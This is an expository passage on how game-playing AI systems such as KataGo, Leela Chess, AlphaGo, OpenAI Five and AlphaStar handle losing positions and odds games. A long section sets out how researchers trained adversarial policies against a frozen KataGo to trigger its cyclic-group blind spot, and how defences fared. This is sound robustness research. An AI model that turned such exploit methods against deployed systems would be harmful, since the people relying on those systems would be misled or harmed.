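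KataGo also uses the score when it chooses moves, but only as a secondary goal. A program that maximised only its average score would take bad gambles. Suppose one move always wins by a point, and another wins by 50 points 30% of the time and loses by 10 otherwise. The second move has the higher average, eight points, but it loses 70% of the time.

Another change lets the network adapt its local moves to the overall situation. Its basic layers process small areas of the board, so Wu added layers that combine information from the whole board. He notes that strong players of many strategy games prefer simple local moves when winning and complicated ones when losing, and a network can learn this only if it has information about the whole position. The added layers made KataGo stronger, though Wu didn't test whether this adaptation was the reason.

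Ordinary self-play supplies few lopsided positions, partly because the losing side resigns in programs like AlphaZero. Wu put more of them into the training games in several ways:

- In 5% of games, Black may get free moves at the start, up to three on a full-size board. In nine out of ten of these games White gets extra komi to make up for them, so at most one game in 200 starts with a handicap of this kind that nothing offsets.
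- In 5% of games, the komi comes from a much wider range than usual and can put one side more than 20 points ahead.
- In 2.5% of positions, the program tries an alternative move, sometimes a completely random one, and learns how to answer it.
- Games continue to the end without resignation. Once the losing side's chance has stayed below 5% for five turns, the program searches less and records fewer positions for training, but it still keeps at least a tenth of them.

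Wu thought that these settings probably had little effect on KataGo's strength. He wanted the program to be useful to amateurs, who play with handicaps and reach positions that two strong players never would. His paper therefore shows how to include bad positions in training, but not how much this improves recovery.

### Contempt and odds training in chess

To help Leela play chess from a knight down, its developers changed the program's assumptions about its opponent. It could not aim to lose by less, because chess has no final margin. Leela's network learns from self-play, so its estimates of the chances of a win, a draw and a loss are for games between equally strong players. Since version 0.30, the Leela software, Lc0, has been able to rescale these estimates during the search. It can allow for less accurate play, which makes draws less common, and for a difference in rating, which favours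 the stronger side. Chess programmers call the rating adjustment contempt.

Rescaling matters because it can change which move looks best. The figures here are invented.

| Move and opponent | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move, equal opponent | 1% | 39% | 60% | 0.205 |
| Sharp move, equal opponent | 8% | 20% | 72% | 0.180 |
| Quiet move, weaker opponent | 2% | 50% | 48% | 0.270 |
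| Sharp move, weaker opponent | 25% | 35% | 40% | 0.425 |

Leela would choose the quiet move against an equal but the sharp one against a weaker player. For knight odds, the developers suggested setting the rating advantage to 250 points. They reported that Leela played reasonably even without a rook and a knight, but poorly without a bishop.

This form of contempt adjusts Leela's evaluations but not the moves that the network suggests, so the developers advised analysts to let the program search at least 10,000 positions. It doesn't weaken the search, so if the opponent has a winning reply that only an engine would find, a long enough search will still find it and treat it as the opponent's move.

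The developers then retrained the network. According to Marcogio9, they used knight-odds games between Leela with contempt and an engine that imitates strong human play. If that engine often makes mistakes in a certain kind of position, Leela gets good results there even though perfect play would beat it. The network learns to rate such positions more highly and to suggest moves that lead to them. The developers expected these skills to carry over to other handicaps, and used the same network in the rook-odds and queen-odds bots.

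The retraining needed relatively little data. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) reports about 200,000 games for the specialised networks, compared with 44 million for AlphaZero. But these networks started from ones that already played chess extremely well, so the smaller figure excludes the games needed to build a strong program in the first place.

### Freezing the opponent's replies

Even with a specialised network, Leela could play worse at odds when it searched for longer. Joshi reports that its play improved only up to a certain number of nodes (positions examined) per move: about 800 at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds.

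This happens because a longer search assumes better play from both sides. Early on, MCTS spreads its visits over several of the opponent's replies, including natural-looking mistakes. As the search continues, it concentrates on the best replies. When Leela is a queen down, those replies refute almost every move, so Leela starts to choose moves as an engine would against an equally strong opponent.

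Joshi's method, search-contempt, lets Leela look further ahead without making the same improvement in its opponent. It works as follows:

1. At Leela's own turns in the search tree, the program searches normally.
2. At each position where the opponent is to move, it also searches normally until it has made a set number of visits.
3. It then records what share of those visits each reply received, and freezes the shares.
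4. On later visits, it picks the opponent's reply at random according to the frozen shares, however good or bad each reply turns out to be.

Suppose Leela can set a trap that only one reply refutes, and it scores 0 after the refutation and 0.8 after any other reply. If search-contempt freezes each reply's share of the visits after ten visits, one of which went to the refutation, the trap's value stays near 0.72. An ordinary search would send more and more visits to the refutation until the value fell close to zero. Leela would then choose a quiet move worth 0.05, even against a human who would probably have fallen into the trap. This is the choice between moves A and B from the discussion of game theory, with the frozen shares as an estimate of how often the opponent finds the refutation.

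Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against the same opponent:

| Nodes per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Ordinary search did worse at 20,000 nodes than at 800, while search-contempt kept improving and won more than three times as many games at the highest setting. The pattern fits the explanation well, but the evidence is limited because Joshi is an independent researcher working alone, the test used one fixed opponent, and the table gives neither the number of games nor a margin of error. Joshi also reports that search-contempt raised the Lichess bots' ratings against humans by about 150 points. That would turn an even match into a 70% score, but ratings from voluntary online games have the biases described earlier.

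The frozen shares also reflect what Leela's own network misses in a short search, and humans may miss other things. A network trained against an imitation of human play may come closer to human mistakes, but Joshi's table doesn't show whether it does.

Search-contempt can backfire against a strong opponent. In an ordinary game between two copies of the program, the program advanced a pawn instead of making a rook move that would have kept the position level. The network rated the new position as almost exactly equal, but a deeper search put it at −0.82, where −1 is a certain loss. In sets of 100 such games, only about five had a winner with ordinary search and little randomness, but more than half had one when the program froze the opponent's replies after five visits. Joshi thinks this helps training, because the search leads to positions that the network misjudges and can then learn from.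 Joshi suggests that such training could also make programs harder to attack, but has not trained a network this way.

### Training on bad positions and modelling the opponent

Joshi's table most clearly measures how much a model of the opponent's errors helps, because the search changes while the handicap and the opponent stay the same. If we treat the missing queen as a mistake and count only a win as recovery, the chance *f* that the mistake cannot be repaired is 0.75 with ordinary search at 20,000 nodes and 0.18 with search-contempt. With ordinary search, raising the limit from 800 to 20,000 nodes increased *f* from 0.65 to 0.75. So the extra computation that makes a chess program stronger in level games can make it worse at recovering against a fallible opponent.

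The benefit of training on bad positions is harder to isolate. Leela's specialised networks were trained both from unfamiliar positions and against a humanlike opponent, so their success doesn't show how much each contributed. A better test would train two networks from the same odds positions, one against copies of itself and the other against the humanlike opponent, and then have both play the same humans. SAI's branched games helped its network estimate the score, but Morandin and colleagues did not compare how well the program recovered when trained with and without those games.

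Both SAI's softened view of the score and search-contempt can also hurt a program that uses them at the wrong time. In odds games, the operators choose the settings before the first move. Morandin and colleagues suggest that a program could change its own settings during the game, playing for points while it is far behind and returning to its real chance of winning once the opponent errs. But a program that uses its own evaluation to decide when to switch needs that evaluation to be correct.

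## Go programs that did not notice they were losing

In Go, superhuman programs have kept estimating a high chance of winning while an opponent prepared a decisive capture. The best-known early case happened in a public match, and researchers later found a way to produce such failures on demand.

### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo won the first three. In the fourth it played Black and held a strong position for the first half of the game, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). Lee then played move 78, which the professional commentator Michael Redmond called "really brilliant", and AlphaGo's reply at move 79 was a mistake.

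AlphaGo's evaluation didn't show this at the time. WFDD's *After three losses master go player scores win against computer* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that the value network, which estimates AlphaGo's chance of winning, gave about 70% at move 79 and that the figure "dived" at move 87. AlphaGo, playing Black, therefore chose moves 81, 83 and 85 before the estimate dropped. It isn't clear whether a better move 81 would still have saved the game, so the delay may have made little difference.

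AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves. HuffPost India (2016) quotes Hassabis as saying that Lee had pressured it into a mistake "that it couldn't recover from". The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* reports that Hassabis promised to find out why AlphaGo had made so many mistakes in that game. The late mistakes may be examples of how erratically a program plays when it is far behind, as described in the previous section.

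In the fifth game, AlphaGo apparently made another mistake and still won. Redmond thought it had lost only about five points in a corner. Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that the move could instead have been a creative new idea. The game stayed close until near the end, and Lee resigned after 280 moves. If AlphaGo did recover, it was from a small loss with most of the game still to play.

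### An opponent trained to beat one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) searched systematically for failures like this in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained an adversarial policy ("the adversary") against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from the games it lost.

The training resembled self-play but differed in four ways:

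1. The adversary started with a random network and played against KataGo instead of a copy of itself.
2. When it searched, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. It learned only from its own moves, so it didn't learn to imitate KataGo.
4. Whenever it won more than a set share of its games, it moved on to a stronger opponent, first a later version of KataGo's network and then one that searched further.

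In chess odds games, search-contempt has to estimate the opponent's errors from the program's own short searches, while this adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its moves.

The first adversary exploited the way games end and are scored. Under the computer rules KataGo used, any stone still on the board counts in the final score, even one that human players would agree was lost. The adversary left a few such stones inside KataGo's territory. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with most of KataGo's territory scoring no points.

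Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games, in which KataGo played without search. After KataGo's last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and its average predicted winning margin was 134.5 points. KataGo won 1.2% of the games. The adversary's much smaller network predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of the time, and the adversary won 98.8%. A network could therefore learn to judge these positions accurately, but KataGo's network had not learned to do so in training.

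The researchers fixed this problem with a simple patch that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games, so they trained a second one against the patched program. The second adversary found a weakness that was much harder to fix.

### A ring of stones

In Go, a connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it has a liberty, an empty point next to one of its stones. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring. Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic attack.

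The adversary first places a small group that looks dead, meaning its owner can't save it. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside and takes away its liberties. KataGo could easily end the danger, for instance by capturing the small group inside. But its network rates the ring as safe, so KataGo plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the last liberty.

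David Wu, KataGo's developer, has suggested that the network may count the liberties of a ring-shaped group more than once. To judge a long group, the network has to pass information from stone to stone, and in a ring that information comes back to where it started. A ring nearly out of liberties would then look very secure to the network.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring shape causes the misjudgement. They took positions containing a ring and changed one or two stones to break it, without affecting which groups were safe or which moves were best. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently. This shows that the ring triggers the error, but not that the network counts liberties twice.

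### When the estimate fell

Wang and colleagues describe in detail one game in which KataGo played Black and searched with 1,600 visits per move (a visit is one pass through the search tree). They estimate that this version of KataGo is superhuman at a little over 128 visits per move.

| Move | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 10 | KataGo's estimated chance of winning passes 90% |
| 20 | The adversary starts the small group |
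| 74 | The adversary begins to surround KataGo's stones |
| 189 | KataGo misses its last chance to save the ring |
| About 298 | The game ends |

At move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. A person who had played Go for only a few months might have found one of the saving moves. After move 189 no defence worked, and KataGo played on for another 109 moves with no real chance of winning.

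In most games that the adversary won, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. The last point at which KataGo could still have won came earlier, on average 6.4 moves before the capture in a sample of 25 games with 1,600 visits and 8.4 moves before it in 25 games with ten million visits. So the estimate usually fell after KataGo could no longer win. In some games, though, it swung wildly before it settled.

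The adversary is a very weak player by ordinary standards. Members of the public played more than 2,300 games against it on KGS, a Go website, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, the level of a novice. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another.

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary, which beginners can beat. KataGo normally built a large lead, so each loss must have included at least one decisive mistake. The chance *f* that such a mistake could not be repaired was therefore at least 0.97. The lost ring was worth many points, and by the time KataGo lost it, too little of the board was probably left to contest. This result is very different from the chess odds games, where recovery was easier against weaker opponents.

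KataGo won some games apparently without detecting the threat. Wang and colleagues studied ten games that the adversary lost. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but did not. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, usually with moves that also made sense as a routine way to finish a won game.

### More search

Search should eventually solve the problem, because a program that examined every continuation would find the capture before it happened. The table shows how well the adversary did against KataGo as KataGo searched further. The adversary used 600 visits throughout.

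| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even so, KataGo lost most of its games to a novice-level opponent while using ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

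Search helps only slowly because it relies on the same network. The network overrates the ring in every position along a line of play until the line reaches the capture. Fortresses in chess cause a similar problem.

Wang and colleagues tested this on ten positions, each the last point at which KataGo could have won a game it lost with 1,600 visits. KataGo chose a winning move in two of them with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. These positions came from games against an earlier version of the adversary. The final version, trained against deeper searches, set traps that took longer to close. The researchers took five positions from games it had won when KataGo used a million visits. With a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

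### Other programs and human attackers

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also beat two other superhuman programs, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat either program. The adversary's search was also still predicting the replies KataGo would make, and the other programs often replied differently.

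Humans can adapt the attack better than the adversary program can. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot, then the strongest bot available on KGS. He also won when he let the bot start with three, five and then nine extra stones. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with nine extra stones would be almost certain to beat any opponent. Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat several more programs, including SAI, which was designed to play well at any score.

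These wins show that the attack doesn't depend on one exact sequence of moves and that, once found, it can work without access to the target's network.

### Three kinds of defence

Wu had fixed several earlier weaknesses in KataGo one at a time. For example, Go programs often misread ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board, sometimes for dozens of moves. Wu added a separate routine that reads ladders and passes the result to the network. This kind of fix works only for weaknesses the programmer knows about and can describe exactly.

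He addressed the cyclic attack by training KataGo on it. From December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions in which the attack was under way, many of them chosen by hand. After five months, the original adversary almost never won. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different form of the attack.

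In a follow-up paper, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, because a defence that stops only known attacks gives little protection against an opponent who can adapt. The table gives their main results.

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits | Attack's wins |
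|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic | 4,096 | 59% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

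#### Training on known attacks

The first five rows concern KataGo's own training on attack positions. In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no reason and then needs to recapture one. But a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group that KataGo had treated as dead comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids.

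In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and one of the new cyclic attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack no longer won any of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which used a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. Starting from an existing adversary, they needed 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), less than 1% of the computing used to train its target.

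Wang and colleagues had been more hopeful about this kind of defence. They estimated that an attacker would need roughly 10,000 GPU-days of further training to beat the May 2023 version in 90% of games at 4,096 visits. The two results concern different versions of KataGo and different win rates, but they suggest that the amount of computation an attack needs depends heavily on which variant the attacker happens to find.

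#### Repeated attack and defence

To cover more variants, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo until it could beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this cycle nine times. With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo could usually beat all the earlier adversaries. The final adversary still won 42% of its games against KataGo at 65,536 visits. Training the adversary took about a quarter as much computing as all of its target's training.

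The adversaries varied the shape and position of the small group inside the ring. A human would see little difference between these attacks, and someone who knew how to stop one could stop the others, but KataGo had to learn each variation almost separately.

The experiment also shows that a weak test can make a program look safe. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did badly against the versions of KataGo they trained against, which made those versions look robust. But the adversary from round nine beat every version, even when KataGo used a lot of search. The earlier adversaries had probably settled on poor variants of the attack. Progress in this kind of training is hard to predict. The original adversary also made little headway for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

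The defence did help somewhat. Tseng and colleagues trained two other adversaries against the final version without letting them practise on the intermediate ones. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The defence also lowered the program's rating in ordinary play by about 107 points, though the program remained far above human level.

#### A different network

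Wu's explanation suggested another remedy. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which mostly combines information from neighbouring points, so it may have learned a local method of counting liberties that fails on rings. Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained it entirely by self-play, and it won two of three games against professionals.

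A Go program built on a transformer instead of a convolutional network was also vulnerable to the attack. The original adversary, with no new training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained one won 78% at 65,536 visits. A much deeper transformer might do better, but the result makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely one. A program that plays only copies of itself can misjudge rings in the same way as its opponent, and then neither side exploits the error.

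The transformer became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it became stronger at ordinary Go. Wang and colleagues had noticed something similar in KataGo, where a weak, early network resisted some of the attacks better than later networks did. The early network also seemed to misjudge the danger, but it played many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, and some of them happened to save the group.

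### How much rare positions matter

In KataGo's defense, Wang and colleagues describe rings of this kind as very uncommon in normal play, when nobody is trying to create them. Many players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. To find it, the adversary needed about a million training games and unlimited use of KataGo's network. A person who played KataGo only a few times would have had almost no chance of discovering it.

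So we can infer little from the attack about KataGo's results against ordinary opponents. But the million games are less than 2% of the number KataGo played in its own training, and an attacker has to play them only once. A version of the adversary trained with about half as much computing already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits. Once the adversary was trained, Pelrine could win by studying game records. A program that loses to the attack will probably keep losing to it unless somebody retrains it.

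AlphaGo's loss fits the reply less well. Lee had no copy of AlphaGo to train against, yet in his fourth game he found a position that it misjudged. But he was an exceptional player, and AlphaGo in 2016 was an early program that nobody had tested much against humans. One loss in five games can't show how often strong ordinary play leads to such positions.

A program's robustness depends a lot on whether it can adapt faster than its attacker. In all these experiments, the adversaries trained against programs that stayed the same. Libratus, by contrast, repaired its poker strategy overnight, while the professionals were still looking for weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against one fixed cyclic attack takes little computing. Over their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders, so a program that kept learning could greatly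 increase the computing an attack requires. They suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still experimenting, but they didn't test one.

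## Dota 2 and StarCraft II: matches, public play and repeated exploits

The adversary that beat KataGo practised on a program that didn't learn from its losses. People can do the same thing more slowly by playing a program repeatedly until they find a way to win. They had some opportunity to do so in complex video games against OpenAI Five, which OpenAI built to play Dota 2, and AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play StarCraft II.

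### Leads that compound

In Dota 2, each of the ten players controls one character, called a hero. Heroes earn gold by killing enemy heroes and small computer-controlled soldiers (creeps) and by destroying buildings. They spend the gold on items that make them stronger. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. In StarCraft II, workers gather resources, which the player uses to make more workers, buildings and soldiers. In both games, a side that gets ahead can use its lead to get further ahead, whereas an extra pawn in chess doesn't produce more pawns.

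As a made-up example, suppose that any lead grows by 5% every minute, and that the stronger side also gains half a unit a minute through better play. The table shows the stronger side's lead, which is negative when it is behind.

| At the start | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 17 | 33 |
| −5 | −2 | 3 | 12 |
| −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| −15 | −18 | −23 | −32 |

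When the stronger side is ten units behind, the growth of the opponent's lead exactly cancels the benefit of playing better. The stronger side catches up if the gap is smaller than this and keeps losing ground if it is larger. In the earlier model of chess, the chance of recovery fell gradually as the setback grew. Compounding creates something closer to a point of no return, although luck would make the cutoff less sharp in a real game.

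Dota 2 has a rule that helps the losing side. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* explains that killing a rich, important hero earns more gold than killing a poor one, and that the team ahead has more rich heroes. If leads in the example grew by 2% a minute instead of 5%, the point of no return would move from 10 units behind to 25.

A Dota 2 team that is behind needs to avoid fights it would lose, collect gold where it is safe, and wait for a chance to kill a rich enemy. A StarCraft II player can replace a lost army, but one who has lost many workers has to delay the enemy or damage the enemy's economy. Both comebacks take several minutes of play with no immediate reward.

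### Acting without search

A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with roughly 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. Because most of the map is hidden, many of these decisions depend on guesses about what the enemy is doing.

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar each used a neural network that took in what the program could see and gave a probability for each available action. The network also had a memory of the current game, so it could respond to something that had happened minutes earlier. OpenAI says that Five did not search ahead, and AlphaStar didn't either, so the programs couldn't test an action by working out the opponent's reply, as a chess engine does. Their ability to recover had to come from training.

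Five could still change course quickly. Berner and colleagues added outputs to its network that predicted whether each hero would soon help destroy a particular enemy building. In one game, two of Five's heroes attacked a tower and the predictions for them rose. The human players' heroes then chased them away, and the predictions fell to zero. Five's creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later anyway.

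### Practice from bad starts

OpenAI Five learned by self-play. It played the latest version of itself in 80% of its training games and older versions in the other 20%, so that it wouldn't forget how to beat strategies that its current version no longer used. OpenAI also varied the conditions to prepare Five for the range of strategies that humans use:

- each team received random heroes from the pool that Five could play;
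- heroes bought slightly different items from game to game;
- heroes began with small random changes to their level, gold, speed and other attributes.

Random heroes matter most for recovery, because some line-ups are much better than others. At the start of games against humans, Five's estimate of its chance of winning ranged from 2.9% to 95%. Random line-ups must therefore have put one side in serious trouble from the start in some training games. These lopsided positions arose in Five's ordinary self-play, whereas KataGo's developer had to add them to its training deliberately.

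Five's rewards may also have helped it recover. Early Go programs played erratically when far behind because every move left them with almost the same chance of winning. Five was rewarded for collecting gold, destroying buildings and keeping its heroes alive as well as for winning, so some actions still earned more than others when the game was nearly lost. Berner and colleagues did not test whether these extra rewards improved its recoveries, but they did train a version on wins and losses alone. It learned much more slowly and seemed to play the early game worse.

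Five's training also had to give weight to distant rewards. During one training run, OpenAI raised the half-life of future rewards from 46 seconds to five minutes. A reward ten minutes away counts for about one eight-thousandth of an immediate one with the shorter half-life, and a quarter with the longer one. The shorter half-life therefore gives the program little incentive to sacrifice a building now and gather strength for later. In a separate experiment, Berner and colleagues continued training a skilled version with longer horizons, and it kept improving up to the longest horizon they tried, which was between 6 and 12 minutes.

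Five's style changed in the same direction. Early in training, it preferred large group fights to gathering resources. It could win in under 20 minutes if it got ahead, but Berner and colleagues write that it "had no way to recover from falling behind" and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. Later versions still played aggressively when ahead, but avoided fights and gathered resources when behind. This is the clearest evidence from either project that training can make a brittle strategy more robust, though it is a description of playing style, not a measurement.

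### The matches of 2017 and 2018

OpenAI's first Dota 2 program played a simplified game with one hero on each side. In 2017 it beat top professionals, according to OpenAI, but other players soon found ways to beat it. One was to get the bot's creeps to chase the human hero around the map, so that the human's own creeps met no resistance and wore down the bot's tower. This avoided the close fighting at which the bot excelled. OpenAI (2019) later acknowledged that clever strategies could exploit this program, and wanted to know whether the same was true of OpenAI Five.

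Five's first major public test came in August 2018 against five strong players, four of whom had played professionally. OpenAI (2018) reported that, once the teams had chosen their heroes, Five estimated its chance of winning at 95% in the first game and 76.2% in the second. It won both in under 25 minutes. For the third game, the audience chose a deliberately poor line-up for Five, which then estimated its chance at 2.9%. The estimate reached 17% at one point, but Five lost after almost 36 minutes.

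This third game resembles an odds game in chess, and Five partly recovered, with its estimated chance of winning rising from 2.9% to 17%. If Five's estimates were accurate, it would win 17% of the games that reached 17%. At most about one game in six could then rise that far, because a larger share would put Five's overall win rate above 2.9%. But the estimates came from self-play, where both teams played like Five. The rise may mean that the humans handled their advantage less well than Five would have.

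Four days later, Five played a private match against Team Secret, a professional team. Five won the first game in 17 minutes, then lost the next two in 49 and 39 minutes. The humans may have learned something from the first game, although three games are too few to be sure.

Later that month, Five lost two games at The International, the annual Dota 2 championship. In the first, the Brazilian team paiN Gaming started well. OpenAI reports that Five regained some ground in the middle of the game before losing to a series of strategic attacks. A team of Chinese stars won the second game after 45 minutes of back-and-forth fighting. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018 results*, Five kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games.

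Packt Hub reports that Five killed more heroes than either human team but missed many opportunities to gather resources. PC Gamer describes both human teams trapping Five's heroes in places they failed to find a way out of. After the August test, PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* had included advice that nobody could beat Five on mechanical skill, only by using hidden areas, items and abilities in unexpected ways. The later losses fit that advice fairly well.

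A rule change may also have exposed Five's dependence on couriers, the units that bring heroes their items. In earlier games, every hero had its own invulnerable courier, and constant deliveries of healing items let Five's heroes keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. At The International, each team had a single courier that could be killed, and Five had trained under this rule for only six days. OpenAI didn't think the change caused the losses.

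Berner and colleagues list 24 major games from June 2018 to April 2019, with their lengths. No game lasted between 32 and 35 minutes.

| Period | Games under 32 minutes | Games over 35 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 2018 | 7 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 5 lost |
| October 2018 to April 2019 | 9 won, 0 lost | 3 won, 0 lost |

Up to August 2018, Five either won quickly or lost. This pattern fits the description of its early style, but stronger opponents also tend to make games longer, and Five wasn't necessarily behind in a long game. Humans conceded nine of the sixteen short games, which ended any chance of a comeback in those games.

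### The world champions and the public

In April 2019, OpenAI Five played a best-of-three match against OG, the reigning world champions. OpenAI attributes the program's improvement since The International mainly to eight times as much training computation. The new version won 99.9% of its games against the 2018 version, although the comparison used newer rules that favoured the new version.

According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG chose its heroes in the first game to exploit Five's supposed trouble with early ambushes and unpredictable play. Five's selection program estimated that OG's first choice raised Five's chance of winning from 52.8% to 65.1%.

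About five minutes into the game, OG killed three of Five's heroes in quick succession, and Five's estimate of its chance of winning fell. At around 18 minutes, Five killed three human heroes in a row and gathered its team in the centre of the map, and its estimate reached 95%. It won after 38 minutes, then won the second game in 21. The first game is the best-documented case of Five recovering from a setback during play and winning. But the setback came early, and Berner and colleagues say it cast doubt on Five's lead, so Five may never have been far behind.

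Five had a larger test later that month in the Arena, where anyone could play against it online for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams, or 99.4%. Those wins include 3,140 games that humans abandoned, some before play had properly begun, which Berner and colleagues count as wins for Five. Excluding the abandoned games, Five lost 42 of 4,117, or about 1%.

Only 29 teams won at all. GamesBeat reports that one of them won ten games, nearly a quarter of Five's losses. The remaining 28 teams shared 32 wins, so most of them won only once. (GamesBeat also counts several teams with two or three wins, which doesn't quite agree with the total given by Berner and colleagues.)

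Ten wins can't be ordinary luck, because even a team that played 100 games with a 1% chance of winning each would have less than a one in ten million chance of winning ten or more. The team must have been much stronger than most, or have found an approach that worked repeatedly, or both. If it found such an approach, Five's risk of losing to that team was much higher than its 1% average loss rate.

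Still, the Arena results suggest that Five did not collapse whenever somebody tried something strange. Thousands of teams had four days to look for a weakness, and very few won more than once. But the search was short compared with the adversary's roughly one million games against KataGo, and many participants were probably playing for fun rather than looking for exploits.

OpenAI later trained a second program, called Rerun, from scratch with the final design and rules. It won over 98% of its games against the version of Five that had beaten the world champions. Rerun learned by the same kind of self-play and was better at the game, so it didn't need to specialise in Five's weaknesses.

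### Why AlphaStar trained in a league

A program trained by plain self-play can keep beating its previous version without getting any better overall. In rock-paper-scissors, a version that mostly plays rock loses to one that plays paper, which loses to one that plays scissors, which loses to rock again. Many armies and strategies in StarCraft II beat one another in similar cycles, so a program that keeps beating its latest copy may forget how to beat an older one.

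Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in 2019, describe DeepMind's solution. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. It then trained in a league of programs with three different roles:

- **Main agents** try to beat everyone. They play themselves in 35% of games and past members of the league in 50%. The other 15% is for former opponents they can no longer beat and for successful exploiters, or for more self-play if there are none.
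- **Main exploiters** look for weaknesses in the main agents, and don't have to play well against anyone else.
- **League exploiters** look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat.

The main exploiters resemble the adversary that attacked KataGo, except that their targets keep learning. Once a main exploiter wins more than 70% of its games against all the main agents, or runs out of time, the league saves a copy. The exploiter then starts again from imitating humans, which makes it more likely to find a different weakness.

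When main agents play past members of the league, they meet the hardest opponents most often. If a main agent beats an opponent with probability *p*, the league chooses that opponent in proportion to (1 − *p*) raised to some power. With a power of 2, an opponent that the main agent beats half the time appears 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. By the end, the league contained almost 900 saved players, so choosing among them equally would have given a main agent very little practice against a rare strategy that beat it.

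Vinyals and colleagues tested the league in a smaller experiment with one map and one match-up. The table gives the main agents' Elo rating and a score for the whole league. This score is the league's expected result against another league when each uses the mixture of its own players that is hardest to beat.

| League | Main agents' Elo rating | League's score |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
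| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Training with the exploiters raised the main agents' rating by 284 points, giving them an expected score of about 84% against the version trained without exploiters. The league's score rose even more sharply, which suggests the exploiters helped mainly by removing weaknesses that a good opponent could target.

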